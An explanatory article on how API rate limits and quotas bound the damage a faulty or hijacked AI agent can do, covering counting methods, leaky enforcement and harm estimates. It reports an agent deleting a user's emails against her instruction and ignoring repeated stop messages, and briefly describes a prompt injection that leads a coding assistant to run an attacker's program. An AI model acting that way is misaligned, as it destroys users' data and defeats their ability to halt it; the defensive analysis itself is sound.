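# What API rate limits and quotas bound when AI agents act

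## What are API rate limits and quotas, and why are they proposed as a safeguard for agents?

An API rate limit caps how many requests a program may send to an online service in a given period, such as 60 a minute. A quota caps total use over a longer period, such as 10,000 emails a month. Services had such caps well before anyone connected language models to them. The web's standard error code for "too many requests" dates from 2012. Service operators usually had a different purpose in mind, but security guidance for AI agents now lists the same caps among the measures that limit the damage a faulty or hijacked agent can do.

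An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs, such as listing customers, sending an email or deleting a file. An API key is a secret string that a program attaches to its requests so the service can look up who is making them and what they are allowed to do.

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output can change things outside the conversation. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on such systems, describes the usual cycle. The model plans and selects a tool, the tool runs, and the result goes back into the model's context. This repeats until the agent reaches the goal, exhausts a budget or refuses to go on. A tool call is the structured text in which the model names a tool and gives its inputs. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that runs the tool call, often by sending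 an API request, and handles errors and retries.

Suppose a company asks an agent to remove outdated entries from a list of 10,000 contacts. The model produces a tool call to delete one contact, the harness sends the request with the company's API key, and the service deletes the contact and returns a confirmation. The model then produces the next call. A single instruction from a person may lead to thousands of requests to the service, and if the model has misunderstood "outdated", most of them are wrong.

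### What a limit counts

Rate limits cap usage over a period of time, as do quotas, except for those that cap an amount held (such as twenty virtual machines) and never reset. A concurrency limit caps how many requests may be in progress at once. With a concurrency limit of five, a client can still send thousands of requests an hour, as long as no more than five overlap. When requests exceed any of these limits, the service throttles them, which means it refuses or delays them.

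Engineers do not use "rate limit" and "quota" consistently. *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martinez and Miller, 2026), a draft internet protocol standard at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), uses "quota" for both short-term and long-term caps. It breaks a limit into an amount, a unit, usually a time window, and a "partition" that determines whose use the service adds together. The draft defines three units: requests, bytes of content and concurrent requests. One of its sample policies allows 100 requests per 60 seconds and 1,000 per day. A client running at the full per-minute rate would use up its daily allowance in ten minutes, so the daily cap is the one that matters for anything that runs overnight.

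A rate limit's number means little without its counting scope, which Polli and colleagues call a partition. This is the unit whose requests the service adds together, and it may be a key, a user, an organisation, an IP address or a resource. For example, *API rate limits* lists the default caps for dbt, a platform that companies use to prepare their data for analysis. dbt's administrative API accepts 5,000 requests a minute per account. Its remote connection for language models, which uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP) standard, accepts 5,000 a minute per IP address. Two agents working for the same account share one allowance under the per-account cap, but under the per-IP cap they share one only if their traffic comes from the same address.

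### One refused request

*Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) introduced the error code and gave the example of a website that allows each logged-in user 50 requests an hour. When a user exceeds the limit, the server replies with status code 429, "Too Many Requests", a sentence explaining the rule, and the header `Retry-After: 3600`. A header is a labelled line of information that accompanies a web message, and this one means the client should wait 3,600 seconds. It can also hold a date and time instead, as http.dev's *Retry-After* explains. If the contact-list agent met this limit, it would delete 50 contacts, and the harness would receive a 429 when the agent tried to delete the fifty-first.

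The harness should now wait an hour and then resend the request. A draft by Polli and colleagues adds a `RateLimit` header so that clients can slow down before they reach the limit. The server can use the header to report how much allowance remains and for how long. The draft lets a client either slow down as the allowance runs low or use all of it and then wait. dbt asks clients of its MCP connection to pause after a 429 and to pause longer after each further 429. On dbt's two main APIs, exceeding the limit triggers a five-minute cooldown.

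All of this is advice to the client. Polli and colleagues state plainly in their security notes that throttling does not stop clients from sending requests. The part with force behind it is the server's refusal to carry them out, and here the standards leave servers a lot of freedom:

- A server need not send a 429 at all. Nottingham and Fielding point out that answering every request in a flood consumes resources, and that dropping the connection may be better.
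- They also leave open how a server identifies a user and how it counts requests.
- The advertised number need not be a hard ceiling. In one of the Polli and colleagues examples, a server reports that the client has nothing left for the next 50 seconds, and then serves the client's next request anyway.

That last example makes sense for an operator with spare capacity, who gains nothing by turning a customer away, but less sense for anyone counting on the limit to stop an agent. The server constrains the agent through the cap it enforces at that moment, and the published figure is only a guide to that cap. The draft also excludes access control from the purpose of its headers.

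Services also haven't settled on one way to report their limits. The same header can hold seconds on one service, milliseconds on another and a date on a third, so a harness written for one service may wait far too long on another, or retry far too soon. The draft would fix this, but it is not finished. Pardue, in *draft-ietf-httpapi-ratelimit-headers-10 early Httpdir review*, found the design of the previous version sound but still rated that version "Not Ready", mainly because smaller problems had accumulated.

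### Why services set limits

Polli and colleagues give three reasons why servers use quotas: to avoid overload, to divide computing resources fairly, and to enforce other policies, such as monetization. One customer's runaway script can slow a service down for everybody else, and a provider can sell a larger allowance only if it also has a smaller one. Another reason is to defend against abuse, since quotas also reduce deliberate floods of traffic and mass copying of a site's content.

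dbt's own statement of purpose is short. It applies limits "so integrations stay reliable and predictable". Its numbers follow the load on its systems: the API for exploring a customer's data models gets 500 requests a minute, a tenth of the administrative allowance, because those queries often return more data per call.

Neither dbt nor Polli and colleagues give protecting customers from their own mistakes as a reason for limits. The closest is the draft's "abnormal usage" error type, which a server may send when a pattern of requests suggests unintentional or malicious behaviour by the client. That could help the owner of a malfunctioning agent if the harness passes the message on to a person. But the draft does not define an abnormal pattern or require servers to look for one. One company and one draft standard are also a small sample, and other providers may well word their purposes differently.

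One of dbt's narrower limits shows how protecting servers can differ from restraining agents. Large customers connect dbt to their identity systems, which automatically add and remove employees as users. dbt allows these systems 20 requests every five seconds per account for creating users and replacing user records, but this limit doesn't cover deleting users. dbt notes that other platform limits may still apply to deletions, and it gives no reason for the choice. The choice may make sense for its servers, but someone worried about an agent locking a whole company out of its data would have limited deletions first.

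### The case for limits as a safeguard

An agent's blast radius is the most damage it can do before someone or something stops it. If the contact-list agent holds a key that lets it delete every entry, and nobody will check on it until morning, its blast radius is probably the whole list.

The best-known recommendation to use rate limits as a safeguard for agents is *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*. It comes from a list of weaknesses in applications built on language models, published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit whose lists of software weaknesses are widely used. OWASP defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that allows damaging actions when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, whatever the cause. It includes rate limiting, along with logging and monitoring, among the options that "will not prevent Excessive Agency, but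 can limit the level of damage caused". Rate limits reduce the number of undesirable actions possible in a given period, so monitoring has a better chance of catching them before the damage becomes significant. For prevention, OWASP recommends other measures, such as checking every request against a security policy before a downstream system carries it out.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) includes API rate limits in a pattern for "blast radius control", which nests several layers of containment: a process sandbox, file system isolation, network restrictions, API rate limits and budget caps. Huang and Zhou say this arrangement limits the maximum damage that any single action can cause. That is a fair description of a sandbox, since a process that cannot reach a file cannot delete it. But a rate limit can only let a single action through or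 hold it back, so it is better suited to another danger they name in the same passage, actions that are individually safe and collectively dangerous. Their example of bounded damage is the sandbox in OpenAI's coding tool Codex CLI, and they offer no comparable example for rate limits.

Still, there is a good argument for limits, and it begins with where they sit. Dehghantanha advises operators to treat the model as an untrusted generator of code and to assume that it may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. Such instructions can arrive in material that the agent merely reads. In his example a coding assistant opens a project's description file, finds a line addressed to "the AI", and downloads and runs an attacker's program. A rule in the agent's prompt, such as "delete no more than ten contacts", sits in the same context as the attacker's text, and the model may drop it. A counter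 on the service's own servers is out of reach of that text. (A limit inside the harness has some of this advantage, though less of it if the agent can edit or restart the harness.)

A limit also needs no judgement about intent. The approval gate, another pattern that Huang and Zhou describe, sorts each action by how reversible it is and how much damage it could do, then blocks it, allows it or sends it to a person. They acknowledge that the gate depends on accurate sorting, and that people who see too many approval prompts start to click "approve" by reflex. A limit avoids both problems because it only counts requests. A limit of fifty requests an hour blocks the fifty-first whether an attacker has hijacked the agent, the model has misread its instructions, or a bug in the harness has caused a loop.

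Rate limits also give people time to stop an agent's mistake, even though the limits don't detect it. This is OWASP's own argument and probably the strongest part of the case. If the agent wrongly starts deleting all 10,000 contacts at 50 a second, it finishes in 200 seconds, before most people would have opened the alert. At 60 a minute, it needs about two hours and 47 minutes. If an engineer notices after 20 minutes and revokes the key, 1,200 contacts are gone and 8,800 are left.

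The rate limit saved the contact list because the engineer looked before the deletions finished. Without her, all 10,000 would have gone through by lunchtime, which is presumably why OWASP puts limits and monitoring side by side. The limit also slows an agent that is deleting the right contacts. Huang and Zhou make the general point that tighter containment leaves an agent able to do less.

Cloud Security Alliance's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs* recommends rate limits and quotas for a narrower purpose, as guardrails against "unbounded consumption", meaning excessive use of computing resources and the bills that follow. Counting requests suits that problem well because each one adds to the service's costs. The Cloud Security Alliance also has separate entries for blocking runaway agents and for manual approval of high-cost actions, so it does not rely on limits alone.

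Damage to a customer's records need not grow in proportion to the number of requests. One permitted request might read a single contact, delete a single contact or, if the API offers such a call, delete the entire list. Under a plain request limit, each of these counts as one request. When does limiting the number of requests also limit the harm?

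## How many actions does a limit let through?

A service that advertises a limit of 60 requests a minute may accept 120 in two seconds or only three, depending on how it counts them. Most services count with a fixed window, a sliding window, a token bucket or a leaky bucket. Each method keeps a little information between requests (its state) and uses a rule to decide whether to accept the next one. This rule determines a ceiling, the largest number of requests the service can accept in any period of length T.

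An agent may well stay below the ceiling. If the model takes five seconds to produce each tool call, the agent makes about 12 calls a minute, well under a limit of 60. But if the model writes a short script that loops through the list of 10,000 contacts, and the harness runs it, the script can use up the minute's allowance in about a second. Nobody knows in advance whether an agent will make calls one at a time or write a script, so it is safer to plan for the ceiling.

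### Fixed window

A fixed window needs only a counter and the current window's start time. When a request arrives, the software checks whether the window has ended. If it has, the software resets the counter to zero and starts a new window. In either case, if the counter is below the limit N, the software accepts the request and adds one to the counter.

Each window admits at most N requests. If a window lasts W, a stretch of time T can touch up to ⌈T/W⌉ + 1 windows (the brackets mean rounding up), because it can begin just before one window ends and finish just after another begins. The limit therefore lets through at most N × (⌈T/W⌉ + 1) requests in that time.

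Under a fixed-window limit of 60 requests a minute, an agent that sends 60 in the last second of one minute and 60 in the first second of the next gets all 120 accepted, which is called a boundary burst. If it keeps going, it can fit 180 into 61 seconds. Appwrite, whose software platform for app developers includes such limits, calculates that a limit of 100 a minute can let through 200 requests within a couple of seconds. It still recommends fixed windows as a coarse safety net, for instance against runaway scripts, where it thinks the burst doesn't matter. Whether the burst matters for an agent depends on what each request does.

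Some services start the window at the client's first request instead of at a set clock time. *Rate Limiting Strategies*, the manual of an open-source library called limits, describes such a fixed window. This barely reduces the burst an agent can send across two windows. Under a limit of 60 requests a minute, an agent can send one request to start the window, wait 59 seconds, send 59 more, and then send 60 as soon as the next window opens, for a total of 119 requests in a second or two.

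A longer window also allows a larger burst. Google Cloud resets its daily quotas at midnight Pacific Time. If a quota allows 1,000 requests a day and no limit applies over a shorter period, an agent could make 1,000 requests just before midnight and another 1,000 just after.

### Sliding window

A sliding window has no boundary to exploit. In its exact form, the software stores the time of every request it accepted in the last W seconds. When a new request arrives, it discards any times older than that and accepts the request if fewer than N remain.

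A stretch of time T can be divided into ⌈T/W⌉ pieces no longer than W. Each piece holds at most N accepted requests, so the total is at most N × ⌈T/W⌉. At 60 a minute, that is at most 60 requests in any minute and 3,600 in any hour. The method doesn't spread requests out, though, so all 60 may be accepted in the first second and any others refused for the next 59.

Storing every timestamp takes memory and processing time, so many services use an approximation. Desgats's *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains* describes the one built by Cloudflare, a company that filters and delivers traffic for other organisations' websites. Its software keeps two counts of a client's requests, one for the current minute and one for the minute before, and weights the older count by how much of that minute still falls within the last 60 seconds. In the article's example, the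 limit is 50 requests a minute, and a client made 42 in the previous minute and has made 18 in the current one, which is 15 seconds old. The estimate is 42 × 0.75 + 18 = 49.5, so the client is about to hit the limit.

The weighting assumes that the client spread its earlier requests evenly. If an agent with a limit of 60 requests a minute instead sends all 60 in the last second of one minute, their weight falls over the next minute, and the software admits about one new request a second. Nearly 120 requests get through in 60 seconds, where the exact method would have allowed 60. They cannot all get through at once, though. When Scrimba, a site that teaches programming, tested a limit of 100 across a window boundary, the fixed window let through 200 requests, the exact sliding window 100, and the approximation 101.

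Ordinary traffic rarely comes near this worst case. Desgats reports that, across 400 million requests from 270,000 sources, the approximation wrongly allowed or refused 0.003%. Only three sources exceeded the limit without being blocked, each by less than 15%.

### Token bucket and leaky bucket

A token bucket stores the number of tokens a client has left and the time of the last update. Tokens arrive at a steady rate r, up to a maximum of b, which is the burst capacity. Each request uses one token, and the software refuses a request when less than one token is left. Anthropic's *Rate limits* says the Claude API's limits use this method, with capacity refilled continuously rather than at fixed intervals.

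At the start of the stretch T, the bucket holds at most b tokens, and at most rT more arrive before the end. A client can spend only these tokens, so the total is at most b + rT. Network engineers have relied on this bound for decades. Shenker, Partridge and Guerin (1997), in *Specification of Guaranteed Quality of Service*, used it to calculate the longest delay a piece of data can have in a network, counting bytes instead of requests.

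The leaky bucket turns the picture round. Each accepted request adds one unit to a bucket that drains at a constant rate, and the software refuses any request that would make it overflow. With the same rate and capacity, it accepts and refuses exactly the same requests as a token bucket, so it has the same ceiling. (Some programs use the name for a queue, which holds requests back and releases them at a constant rate. If an engineer stops the agent, requests already in the queue may still go through.)

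The generic cell rate algorithm, which comes from telecommunications, gets the same result by storing only the time when the next request would be due if the client spaced its requests evenly. For 60 requests a minute, the spacing is one second. The algorithm accepts a request if it arrives no more than a set tolerance before it is due, then moves the due time one second later. If the request arrived late, the algorithm counts that second from its arrival. With a tolerance of 59 seconds, a client that has been idle can send 60 requests at once. The sixtieth is 59 seconds early, exactly the tolerance, so the algorithm would reject a sixty-first. After that, it can accept one more request each second, so the ceiling is again 60 + T, with T in seconds.

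"60 a minute" fixes the refill rate of a bucket and leaves its capacity open. Anthropic warns its customers that it might enforce such a limit as one request per second, in which case even a short burst triggers errors. The most that each version of "60 a minute" can let through is:

| Method | In 2 seconds | In a minute | In an hour | In a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | 120 | 120 | 3,660 | 86,460 |
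| Exact sliding window | 60 | 60 | 3,600 | 86,400 |
| Token or leaky bucket, capacity 60 | 62 | 120 | 3,660 | 86,460 |
| Token or leaky bucket, capacity 1 | 3 | 61 | 3,601 | 86,401 |

In the first two seconds, the strictest version of the limit allows 3 requests and the loosest allows 120. Over an hour, the totals they allow differ by less than 2%. The choice of version therefore matters a lot if an agent can do its damage in a few seconds, but hardly at all if it runs overnight before anyone checks.

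### Caps that reset and caps that don't

All of these formulas grow without bound as T increases. At 60 a minute, an agent that nobody stops can make more than 31 million requests in a year. A lower limit or a longer window only slows this growth. For example, a quota of 10,000 emails a month still allows 120,000 in a year.

A cap on total requests that never resets allows the same number however long an agent runs. If an operator issues a key that permanently stops working after 500 requests, the agent can make at most 500 requests with it, even over a decade. Of the limits discussed so far, only this one sets a finite maximum on what an agent can do when no one knows how long it will run before someone notices.

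Few of the caps that cloud providers publish limit the total number of actions an agent can ever take. Google Cloud's caps on the number of virtual machines a customer holds, for example, don't reset with time, but the customer gets room back by deleting a machine. An agent under a cap of 100 can't hold more than 100 machines at once, but the quota doesn't limit how many times it can delete a machine and create another.

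Anthropic also has a monthly spending cap on its API, which is $500 for customers on its "Start" tier. Requests over the cap return the same 429 code as a rate limit, but without the header that gives the wait time, and automatic retries fail until access resumes. Access returns at midnight UTC on the first of the next month, or sooner if the customer gets a higher limit. Without a higher limit, an agent that reaches the cap on the third of the month is stopped for about four weeks, which gives someone plenty of time to investigate, but one that reaches it on the evening of the 31st may resume within hours.

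### Several limits at once

Services often apply several limits together and accept a request only if all of them allow it, so the total for a given period can't exceed the lowest of the separate ceilings. Aboul-Magd, in *T-Spec Examples for Audio-Video Bridging*, writes this for network traffic as min(M + pT, b + rT), where p is a peak speed and M is the size of the largest packet. The peak-speed ceiling, M + pT, starts lower but climbs faster, so it is the limit for short periods until it passes the bucket's ceiling, b + rT.

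Suppose a service adds three limits to the 60 a minute, namely 5 a second, 1,000 an hour and 5,000 a day, all with exact sliding windows. Each column shows what one limit would allow by itself:

| Stretch of time | 5 a second | 60 a minute | 1,000 an hour | 5,000 a day | All four together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 50 | 60 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 50 |
| 10 minutes | 3,000 | 600 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 600 |
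| 1 hour | 18,000 | 3,600 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 day | 432,000 | 86,400 | 24,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 30 days | 12,960,000 | 2,592,000 | 720,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 |

A script running at full speed would hit the per-second limit immediately, the per-minute limit after 12 seconds, the hourly limit in the 17th minute, and the daily limit after about four and a quarter hours. If someone checks on the agent once a day, only the daily limit of 5,000 determines how much it can do between checks.

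A set of limits can easily include one that has no effect. Microsoft's *Advanced request throttling with Azure API Management*, a guide to a product that companies put in front of their own APIs, has a sample that allows each IP address 10 calls a minute and 1,000,000 calls a month. At 10 calls a minute, a client can make only about 438,300 calls in a month, so the monthly call limit is never reached. The sample also caps data at 10,000 kilobytes a month. A client calling at full speed would reach that cap before the month ended if its calls averaged more than about 23 bytes. Almost all real calls are larger than that, so the data cap is the limit that determines how many calls such a client can make in a month.

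When a service sets limits in different units, the one an agent reaches first can depend on what the agent sends. Anthropic limits both requests and tokens, which here are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. One of its tiers allows 1,000 requests and 2 million input tokens a minute for the model Claude Opus 5. An agent that sends 20,000 new tokens with each request reaches the token limit after 100 requests, a tenth of the request limit. If most of the text repeats what the agent sent before and the service has cached it, those tokens don't count, and the agent may reach the request limit first.

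A service can also set a concurrency limit, which caps how many requests can be in progress at once but doesn't fix a rate. If the limit is K and each request takes d seconds, an agent can start at most K × ⌈T/d⌉ requests in T seconds. With a limit of five, that is 90,000 requests an hour if each takes a fifth of a second, and 600 if each takes 30 seconds. Google Cloud says it usually applies such limits to long-running operations, such as requests to create computing resources, which can run for an hour. A limit of five would allow about five of those an hour. Deleting a record usually takes a fraction of a second, so the same limit would barely slow down an agent that deletes records.

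### Why enforcement can be looser than the formula

The formulas assume that one accurate counter sees every request before the service answers it. Large services run on many machines, often in different locations, and making every request wait for a central counter would slow them down. Cloud providers are fairly open about not doing this. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells API Gateway, which sits in front of a customer's API and throttles requests with a token bucket. AWS's *Throttle requests to your HTTP APIs for better throughput in API Gateway* describes the limits as "targets rather than guaranteed request ceilings". Microsoft warns that rate limiting in its product is "never completely accurate", and that the error varies with traffic and other conditions.

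One reason a limit lets through extra requests is that its counters update late. In a post on AWS's public forum, *How precise is API Gateway throttling?*, a user described testing a limit of 20 requests a second. The user sent 100 requests at once and expected 80 refusals, but usually about 80 requests got through, and sometimes all 100. The user didn't give the burst capacity, so the settings may have allowed some of the excess. AWS replied that the requests had reached different machines, which take a few seconds to share their counts. The shared token bucket then goes below zero, and the service refuses all requests until it has refilled, so the average over an hour may still be roughly within the limit.

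Classmethod's *I researched how to introduce rate limiting to a site* found the same pattern at Cloudflare. With a limit of 10 requests per 60 seconds, a tester sent 100 requests in 10 seconds, and Cloudflare refused only a few. Cloudflare checked each request against a locally stored count that lagged behind the true one.

During such a lag the limit does not restrict the client, so the number of excess requests is roughly the client's request rate multiplied by the length of the lag. In another post on the AWS forum, *AWS WAF rate limit not honored*, a user describes setting a limit of 10 requests per five minutes on AWS WAF, a firewall that filters web requests. When they sent one request every 15 seconds, the firewall blocked the thirteenth. When they sent requests in a tight loop, it accepted 159 in about a minute before it started blocking. This is one person's report, but it is consistent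 with AWS's *Rate-based rule caveats*, which says the excess usually lasts less than 30 seconds but can last several minutes. A script that deletes 50 contacts a second would delete 1,500 in 30 seconds, and a lag of several minutes could be long enough for it to delete the whole list, regardless of the configured limit.

A limit permanently lets more requests through when each location keeps its own counter, because the counts are never combined. Cloudflare's *Request rate calculation* explains that the company's data centres share counters only within the same geographical location. Microsoft enforces rate limits separately in each region, but its quotas use one global counter. A client that can reach three regions gets three times the rate, which in Microsoft's sample would be enough for the million-call quota to take effect. One agent on one machine will seldom benefit, since a network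 normally sends its traffic to the nearest location, but many copies of an agent might.

Quotas are not necessarily exact either. Microsoft notes that its product may keep accepting requests for a short time after a client reaches its quota if the underlying machines restart. AWS's *Usage plans and API keys for REST APIs in API Gateway* tells customers not to rely on usage plan quotas or throttles to control costs or block access to an API. It suggests using AWS WAF, the same firewall that let 159 requests through a limit of 10, to manage requests and a budget-monitoring tool for costs.

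A limit can also switch off. When Cloudflare's infrastructure is overloaded, its rate limiting rules "fail open": the service may skip the counting and let requests through to avoid turning away legitimate traffic. Customers get no signal when this happens. An operator relying on the limit to slow an agent down would have to find out from their own server logs.

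## How much harm can build up while an agent stays within its limit?

To turn a ceiling on requests into a ceiling on harm, an operator needs two more numbers. One is the harm per call, h, which is the most damage that a single permitted request can do. The other is the stopping time, t, which runs from the first wrong action until someone or something has noticed it and cut the agent off. A token bucket with capacity b and refill rate r accepts at most b + r × t requests in that time, and none of them does more than h, so:

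total harm ≤ h × (b + r × t)

For a fixed-window limit, the fixed-window ceiling replaces the part in brackets. Either way, the bound covers only requests the limit counts, and it assumes the limit works as configured. It also requires h to be a true maximum, including any way one action makes another worse. For example, deleting a backup may do no damage by itself, but it can turn a later deletion from a nuisance into a permanent loss.

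The service sets b and r, usually to suit its servers. The operator determines t through monitoring, working hours and how quickly someone can revoke a key. The action determines h. An operator can lower h by giving the agent a key that permits fewer kinds of action, but a rate limit does not change h.

Burst capacity has the same effect as extra stopping time, because the bound can also be written as h × r × (t + b/r). A bucket that holds 60 and refills at 60 a minute adds one minute to t.

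### Emailing the wrong customers

Suppose a firm asks an agent to email customers about a refund, and the agent picks the wrong customers. The email service allows 60 requests a minute, plus an initial burst of up to 60, and each request sends one message. If someone stops the agent after 35 minutes, it will have sent up to 60 + 60 × 35 = 2,160 messages. If it starts at 10 p.m. and nobody checks on it until 8 a.m., it will have sent up to 36,060.

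If each request can have 100 recipients, the first figure rises to 216,000 and the second to 3,606,000, with the agent still within its limit.

Whether the limit has protected anyone depends on how many customers the firm has. If it has 2,000 and the agent sends each of them one message, it can reach the last one after 32 minutes and 20 seconds. Someone who stops it after 35 minutes is too late, and the limit has protected nobody. With 100 recipients per request, 20 requests reach every customer, and a full bucket allows 60 at once. (An agent that keeps going can send duplicates, about 18 per customer by morning, but the first wrong email probably does most of the harm.)

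A rate limit reduces the harm only if someone stops the agent before it runs out of things to damage. A limit of 60 emails a minute also doesn't slow a model that writes each email individually and produces only 12 a minute.

The table shows the largest number of customers, out of 2,000, who could receive a wrong email if the agent sends one message per request as fast as it can. Without a limit, it sends 50 messages a second.

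| Limit | Stopped after 1 minute | After 10 minutes | After 35 minutes | After 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 60 a minute, bucket of 60 | 120 | 660 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 6 a minute, bucket of 6 | 12 | 66 | 216 | 2,000 |

Slowing the agent helps a lot when someone is watching. Suppose an employee gets a copy of every outgoing email, sees that the first one is wrong, and takes ten minutes to find and revoke the key. Under the limit of 60 a minute, at least 1,340 customers never get the email. Without a limit, the agent would have emailed all 2,000 in 40 seconds. The stricter limit spares far more customers, but it also makes a correct mailing to all 2,000 take about five and a half hours.

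An operator can also work backwards from the harm they are willing to accept. If they would accept 500 wrong emails and the limit is 60 a minute, someone has to stop the agent within (500 − 60) / 60 minutes, or 7 minutes and 20 seconds. If nobody can react that fast, the operator needs a lower limit or another safeguard.

The stopping time in the table is fixed, which overstates the benefit of the stricter limit. People often notice a mistake because of the damage it does, so they take longer to notice a slower agent's mistake. Suppose the firm learns of the mistake from complaints, one recipient in 100 complains immediately, and someone acts after the fifth complaint. By then the agent has sent about 500 emails, whatever its speed. If stopping it takes another ten minutes, it sends 600 more at 60 a minute or 60 more at 6 a minute. The totals are 1,100 and 560, so making the agent ten times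 slower reduces the harm by only about half.

### The OpenClaw inbox

Stopping time includes the time it takes to halt an agent after someone notices a mistake. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, watched the open-source agent OpenClaw delete her email. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini it was running on.

Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue's account. She had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness replaces older parts of a conversation with a summary to make room for more. She said the agent lost her instruction during compaction.

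On his weblog, Simon Willison describes Yue's screenshots of what happened next. At 6:00 pm she asks the agent what it is doing. She writes "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent keeps running commands. One is described in a comment as a "nuclear option", to trash everything in the inbox from before 15 February that is not on a list of emails to keep.

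Reports disagree on how many emails the agent deleted. TechBriefly (2026) says Yue reported on X that the agent deleted more than 200, but the posts the article quotes contain no number. Windows Central and the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) both say "hundreds". Pring's (2026) headline is *Meta exec goes viral after AI email assistant deletes her entire inbox*, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails and gives no count. "Hundreds" seems the safest reading, but these reports don't support an exact figure.

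In Windows Central's account, Yue stopped the deletions by killing all the processes on the computer, and the agent apologized in a conversation afterwards. TechBriefly's version could give the impression that the agent noticed its own error and stopped.

Yue was watching and objected within about a minute of asking what was going on, but at least three minutes passed between her question and the end of the incident. A limit of 60 requests a minute with a bucket of 60 allows 240 requests in three minutes, which could have been enough to delete every email in TechBriefly's count if the agent deleted one per request. A limit of 6 a minute with a bucket of 6 would have allowed 24. Even the lower limit would help little if one request could trash a batch of emails.

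A working stop button on her phone would have shortened t under any limit. Her messages went to the model, which could continue despite them, whereas killing the processes stopped the harness from running anything. The harm per email may also have been small, since mail services commonly keep trashed messages for a few weeks.

### Slowing down computer worms

The idea that slowing a harmful process gives people time to react is much older than AI agents, and some engineers have tested it. In 2002 Matthew Williamson, of Hewlett-Packard's research laboratory in Bristol, proposed it as a defence against worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another. His paper, *Throttling Viruses*, starts from the problem that worms spread far faster than people can respond. An infected computer tries to contact as many different machines as it can, as fast as it can, while a healthy one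 makes fewer connections, many of them to machines it has contacted recently.

His "virus throttle" therefore limits only connections to new machines. *Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) describes a version that keeps a list of up to five recently contacted addresses and lets connections to them through immediately. When the list is full, connections to any other address join a queue, and the software releases one address from the queue each second. If the queue reaches 100 entries, the software blocks all further connection attempts from the computer.

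They first measured how quickly the throttle stopped a single infected computer. Nimda, a real worm that attempts more than 100 connections a second, filled the queue in a quarter of a second, and only one connection got out. They also wrote a harmless test worm whose speed they could set. At 100 attempts a second, the throttle stopped it in 0.91 seconds and let out one connection. At 20 attempts a second, the throttle took 5.44 seconds and let out five connections.

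They then released Nimda on a network of 16 vulnerable computers and repeated each experiment ten times. With no throttles, Nimda infected all 16 in just over 20 minutes on average. Throttling a quarter or half of the computers made little difference. With three quarters throttled, Nimda reached only about half the machines in the same time and still hadn't reached all 16 after more than 70 minutes. With every machine throttled, it didn't spread.

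These are good results, though the throttle's own designers produced them on a small laboratory network. The limit of one new address a second restricted the damage for the first few moments, and the block at 100 queued entries then ended it without waiting for a person. Most API rate limits have no such second step. After refusing a thousand requests, a service may still accept the next one when the bucket refills. An operator could add such a step by having the harness, or a monitor outside it, suspend an agent after many refusals.

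The throttle also counts connections to new machines rather than all requests. This is a closer measure of harm, because every new machine is a potential victim for a worm, while repeat connections to the same machine matter less. Williamson later designed an email version on the same principle, since a virus sends messages much faster than people do and to different addresses. A firm whose agent sends email could likewise count new recipients, so that one request addressed to 100 of them would use 100 units of the allowance.

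The throttle's method of separating harmful traffic from normal traffic is harder to apply to agents. In preliminary tests on traffic from Hewlett-Packard's own network, the throttle misidentified none of the legitimate connections as a worm. A company that uses an agent for bulk work can't rely on such a clear difference, because an agent that emails the wrong 2,000 customers produces the same pattern of requests as one that emails the right 2,000. A block that stops the mistaken emails will also interrupt the correct ones.

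In BBC News' *Computer viruses face slow down* (2002), Williamson says virus writers could get round the throttle by writing slower viruses, but that this would give technicians more time to deal with them. That is a good argument if technicians will recognise a slow virus. When an agent makes a mistake, the extra time only helps if somebody checks whether it is emailing the right people.

### Copying WhatsApp's list of users

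If nobody intervenes, there can be enough time to finish even an enormous task. WhatsApp lets its app upload phone numbers from a user's address book and returns the ones that have accounts. In *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp*, Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues (2025) generated 63 billion plausible mobile numbers for 245 countries and used this feature to check them from one server with five accounts. They found 3.5 billion registered numbers. The measurements, which also collected public profile information, ran from mid-December 2024 to mid-April 2025.

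The researchers ran five sessions at a time, each checking about 7,000 phone numbers a second, and no rate limit held them back. They had expected WhatsApp to block them quickly, but it imposed only one temporary ban, which they attribute to an error on their side.

A limit on requests might not have held them back either, because they put 50,000 phone numbers into each query. At 7,000 numbers a second, a session sends one query about every seven seconds, and five sessions together send about 42 a minute. The entire search needed about 1.26 million queries, or three weeks at full speed, and would have fit under a limit of 60 requests a minute.

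A limit on how many phone numbers could be checked could have made a big difference. Gegenhuber and colleagues compare their work with an earlier study by Hagen and colleagues, who checked 50.5 million American numbers in 34 days through WhatsApp's official app. Hagen's team checked about 62,000 numbers an hour, while Gegenhuber's checked roughly 126 million. At the earlier pace, checking 63 billion numbers would take about 116 years. The two studies used different software, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of a rate limit. But it shows that a slow pace can protect a very large collection even if nobody is watching, though the firm with 2,000 customers had little protection after half an hour.

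WhatsApp took more than nine months from the start of the enumeration to put countermeasures in place, although the researchers made no attempt to hide. Their server had a university address and a contact email for complaints. In September 2024, before the enumeration began, they had told Meta that these parts of WhatsApp seemed to have little or no rate limiting. In April 2025 they reported that large-scale enumeration had worked, and in July they confirmed that it still did. WhatsApp contacted them at the end of August, and its countermeasures were in place by early October. One of them caps how many different accounts a user can look up over the lifetime of their own account.

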